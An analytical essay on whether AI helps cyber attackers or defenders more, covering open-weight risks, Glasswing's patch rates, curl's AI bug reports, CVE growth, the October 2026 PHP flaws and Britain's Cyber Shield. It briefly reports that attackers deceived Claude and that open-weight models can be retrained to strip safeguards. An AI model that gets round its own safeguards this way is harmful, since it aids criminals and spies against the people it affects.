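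Anthropic could ban the spies and criminals it caught using Claude because their requests went through its servers. The maker of an open-weight model can't do this, because anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Even if the maker later finds that the model has a dangerous ability, it cannot recall the copies.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to six months, according to AISI figures cited by KBY Technologies, so the NCSC expects abilities like those in the Zero Energy test to reach open models during 2027. A guest commentary for RUSI makes a similar prediction about Mythos Preview, noting that OpenAI and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group were already developing comparable systems. A former head of the NCSC, quoted in Computer Weekly, is most worried about new actors gaining access to powerful cyber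 capabilities. Restricting a model may give defenders a few months' head start, which helps only if they fix weaknesses in their systems during that time.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took the opposing view in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), arguing that wide access lets large institutions use their far greater computing power to keep small malicious actors in check. He also doubted that keeping models closed would stop hostile states from stealing them. Other advocates add that a hospital or a volunteer programmer can run an open model on private code without sending the code to another company or needing that company's approval for security work.

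These benefits are real, but they depend on defenders acting on what they find. A well-staffed bank can use a free model to search its software for flaws every night. A small water utility may never install the model, and any attacker who installs it can use it against thousands of such utilities. Closed models are hardly secure either, since attackers have deceived Claude and bought access through illegal resellers. The case against open weights is strongest for the most capable models, on which Anthropic has found no malicious cyber activity so far.

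### Noisy attacks and old weaknesses

Skeptics reply that real AI-run attacks are easy to detect and rely on weaknesses defenders have known about for years. The NCSC agrees on both points. It says the tools the AI agents used in the autumn's attacks gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, and it thinks attacks by the newest models would probably be detectable too.

The noise an AI agent makes helps defenders only if someone is monitoring for it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an intrusion at that speed that began at midnight would be over before most office staff arrived. A company with analysts on duty all night might stop it, but the small organizations newly at risk from cheap attacks seldom have any. The evidence that AI agents are noisy is also biased, because investigators mostly study the attacks they detect and might miss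 a quiet agent entirely.

Attackers' reliance on old weaknesses is better news for defenders, who already know how to fix them, and it counts against the idea that AI has given attackers a new weapon that can't be stopped. According to Martin, the NCSC's Richard Horne made the same point in November, but warned that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities "at a scale that was once unimaginable". The NCSC wants organizations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. An organization that takes a week to schedule a server restart cannot do that, however good its AI tools are.

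## The case that AI favors defenders

Attackers have traditionally had an advantage because a defender has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Security specialists call this the defender's dilemma. Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) makes the best-known argument that AI can reverse it. Google attributes the dilemma partly to the internet's design, which was meant to move information, not to protect it. Developers then added layers of software that hid the growing complexity without removing it. Attackers can pick the weakest of millions of organizations, most of which have no IT staff, and even a large company's analysts can receive more alerts than they can handle.

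Google argues that AI that reads code and sorts alerts could make expert attention more widely available and "help turn every organization into a competent defender". Google also notes that over 40% of the zero-days it discovered in 2022 were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities. If AI had searched for similar mistakes after each report, it might have caught many of them. In March 2024 Phil Venables, then Google Cloud's security chief, told Cybersecurity Dive that defenders would gain a significant advantage within three to five years. That window runs from 2027 to 2029, so evidence from 2026 can't yet disprove the prediction.

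The dilemma applies mainly to getting in, since an intruder who is already inside has to avoid every alarm.

### Advantages that only defenders have

A software company can give an AI model its source code, its change history and a test copy to attack, while outsiders often have only the finished program. The company can also check new code before release. When it fixes a flaw in a browser that updates itself, most users soon get the fix, and any attacker who was keeping the flaw secret can no longer use it against them.

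Mythos Preview reportedly helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*. The same commentary puts the price of a zero-day browser exploit at a few hundred thousand to several million dollars, and cites RAND research that such exploits stay useful for 6.9 years on average. Nobody disclosed how severe the 271 flaws were, and most were probably worth far less than those prices. But fixing even a few serious ones could make a spy agency's expensive exploits useless.

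These advantages are smaller for open-source code, which attackers can read too, and for organizations such as hospitals that run other people's software.

### What the AI companies argue and sell

Anthropic accepts that AI has made flaws easier to find than to fix, but says that meeting this challenge "will make our software far safer than before" (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI said in December 2025 that defenders were often outnumbered and short of resources, and that it wanted its models to give them a significant advantage. Microsoft argued in 2023 that security staff were at a disadvantage and that AI would let them respond much faster.

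These companies would all profit if customers agreed that AI favors defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models, and OpenAI has a version for security work, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Microsoft made its argument while launching Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams. Google sells AI Threat Defense, which uses its Gemini models. In its 2024 paper, Google also urged governments not to limit the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Its argument about defense is serious, but such limits could also close a large market to it.

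### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best public test of automated repair was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The organizers planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs, so they had a known set to score against. They awarded more points for a working patch than for finding a flaw.

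According to DARPA, the seven finalists' systems analyzed 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77%, and patched 43. The 77% is the combined result, although Bengio and colleagues attribute it to a single system. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152.

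Patching four out of five discovered flaws at that price is strong evidence that AI can do the technical part of repair. The competition left out the other parts, such as a volunteer deciding whether to trust a stranger's patch or a hospital restarting a server to install it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026). Early results were good at companies that fix their own products. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

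By October, Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic then merged it with another program and created three levels of access for defenders, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. In November, Anthropic said it had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

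Outsiders can check only a small part of this. The German news site KIberblick points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software without reporting it to any public register. The public record covers only flaws that Anthropic itself found in open-source projects. Volunteers often maintain these projects, so the record probably covers the software that is repaired most slowly.

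### How many of the flaws get fixed

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been Glasswing's most persistent critic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by November 2, Anthropic's public ledger had marked 217 of its findings as fixed. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked fixed. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

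Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives a higher number, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched, or about 12%. It counts a flaw as patched if maintainers released a patch after receiving the report, even if they never replied. KIberblick compared the sources and found that the 629 include Garrity's 217. The dashboard is therefore the better guide to how many flaws maintainers have patched, but the two records should agree, and Anthropic is responsible for both.

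| What the count covers | Fixed | Total | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked fixed in the ledger, out of everything the models flagged | 217 | 37,966 | 0.6% |
| Marked fixed in the ledger, out of flaws reported to maintainers | 217 | 5,083 | 4% |
| Patched according to Anthropic's dashboard, May 2026 | 97 | 1,596 | 6% |
| Patched according to Anthropic's dashboard, November 2026 | 629 | 5,087 | 12% |

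The first row is the least fair, because maintainers can't fix what nobody has told them about. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings by November, and Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits its pace.

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number of unpatched reports tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500. Some of those were too recent to expect a patch yet, and some were false alarms that needed none.

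Two of Garrity's other criticisms are weaker than they look. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity writes that Anthropic added only 15 fixes between September and November. The dashboard's count rose by 208 in that time, from the 421 that Garrity had recorded in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Garrity also treats a jump in duplicates, from two to 1,670, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as repeats of its own findings, so the jump suggests poor sorting instead. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so has reason to play down a rival source, but its main point still holds because even 12% is low.

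Anthropic's 12% is a snapshot, so the eventual share will be higher, but it is far below the 50% that defenders must exceed in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model before better discovery helps them. Maintainers may also have less time to patch. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline may lead maintainers to patch faster, but attackers could also learn the details of flaws that are still unpatched.

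A released patch then has to reach the machines that need it. Britain's NCSC has told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes decades of mistakes. It also warned that some legacy systems may no longer be viable because nobody can secure them, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. AI can find more flaws in such a system, but its owner may still have to replace it.

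### What open-source maintainers say

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer tool built into billions of devices. In a July 2025 blog post, *Death by a thousand slops*, he wrote that about a fifth of that year's security reports were worthless AI text. Only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. Each bad report still took volunteers' time, and curl stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026 to discourage people from sending junk.

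AI was already proving useful to skilled people. In autumn 2025 a researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent the curl project a long list of problems found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. By March 2026 a Linux kernel developer who posts as wtarreau was saying that security reports had risen from two or three a week two years earlier to five to ten a day, and that most were now correct.

The same developer suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them, so the flood of reports might be clearing an old backlog. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run under that condition. A reader, rgmoore (2026), replied in *Significant raise of reports* that the way to make sure the backlog clears is to examine new code just as closely before accepting it. The backlog may never clear if AI mostly helps people write more code.

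Anthropic's strongest models have found real vulnerabilities in curl, but the maintainers have rejected most of the findings they have judged. In May, Mythos Preview produced five vulnerabilities described as confirmed. After hours of checking, the maintainers accepted only one, of low severity. By November, curl had published 34 later reports from Anthropic, of which it had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and not yet judged nine. Since October 26, the project has required reports of low and medium severity to be submitted publicly because it was receiving so many.

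Six of the 25 reports that curl had judged were real, or 24%, while the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Part of the gap arises because curl's code is unusually well tested, which leaves fewer real flaws to find, and because Anthropic's figure counts real bugs that maintainers already knew about or don't plan to fix. Anthropic has also begun sending some reports without human review to projects that ask for them, through a service called OSS Scanner (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026). This leaves the checking to maintainers, who have the least time for it.

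Exaggerated severity ratings make maintainers' jobs harder. In September, Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A volunteer with one free evening can't use the ratings to decide what to fix first if nearly everything is rated urgent.

Careful checking seems to help. KIberblick runs a small AI search for flaws and verifies each one before reporting it, with evidence that maintainers can reproduce. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects. That is eight findings per project, close to Anthropic's average of 7.5, so the number of reports per project doesn't obviously explain the difference. However, KIberblick is describing its own work and may have chosen projects that respond quickly.

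### Twice as many flaws, but how many more attacks?

VulnCheck counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities in 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, including organizations working through backlogs of unrecorded flaws. Most of these records are good news for defenders in one sense, because someone reported the flaw to the maker instead of keeping it for an attack.

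VulnCheck also said that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4%. If that share was the same in both years, the number of exploited flaws would still roughly double along with the total, from about 670 to 1,400.

The real increase is probably smaller, because of how VulnCheck calculates the share. It divides the number of flaws first known to be exploited in a period, whatever their age, by the number of flaws published in that period (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*), so the share is not the chance that a new flaw will be exploited. The share also hasn't been steady for long, as it fell from 2.7% in late 2023. In 2025, VulnCheck recorded 884 newly exploited flaws (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*), which works out at 1.8% of that year's total. An increase from 884 to 1,400 would be about 60%.

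Even 1,400 may be too high. VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, up 10% on the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose 45%. To reach 1,400 by mid-November, the monthly number would have had to rise from about 80 to about 200 after June. Attackers may have sped up that much, but the 1.4% may just be the first-half figure repeated. At the first half's pace, the total by mid-November would be about 870, or 0.9% of the flaws published.

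Data from the first half of 2026 is somewhat encouraging for defenders. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025, although many more flaws were published. Of 1,061 flaws that Garrity could link to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. But the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's exploited list fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers could also still exploit many of the 2026 flaws, since exploitation may come months or years after publication. Google's narrower count of exploited flaws also rose, and more steeply.

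### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Up to that point, events had largely fit Google's argument, with defenders looking first, finding the flaws and producing a fix everyone could use.

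But word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to build exploits before website owners could update. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their own sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). They accepted some of the disruption an attack might have caused in order to avoid a possible break-in. A small business with nobody watching the news that day couldn't take the same precaution.

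SC Media UK reported that by October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, so working exploits existed within five days. But nobody had reported mass exploitation. The defenders seem to have won this race, although a quiet break-in could take much longer to discover, and they might have lost if attackers had found the flaws first.

### Britain's planned Cyber Shield

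The British government wants to fix security weaknesses faster across the country. In July 2026, its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out a plan called Cyber Shield, in which "red" AI agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would fix them and contain attacks. Organizations would keep control of their own agents, but the agents would share what they learned, so that lessons from an attack on one hospital could help protect others. The plan also includes national scans for exposed systems and automatic blocking of malicious websites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

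The NCSC intends to start with government and critical infrastructure, then move to systems that companies can sell more widely. Blocking a known malicious website is relatively easy because a mistake is simple to reverse, but letting an agent change a hospital's live network is much harder, for the reasons Chismon gives.

Practitioners quoted in Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) welcomed the idea but doubted it would work as quickly as promised. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio pointed to old equipment, slow patching and the cost for public bodies. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a training company, asked whether anyone would act on a national scanner's findings or whether they would "simply disappear into the abyss". Glasswing's backlog suggests that Marriott is right to worry about this.

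Michael Jepson, who runs authorized break-in tests at CybaVerse, said the team commonly finds problems such as weak passwords, poorly enforced login checks and unmonitored systems, which are often failures of process that an AI agent wouldn't flag. The NCSC admits that Cyber Shield "faces significant delivery challenges" and that government cannot build it alone.
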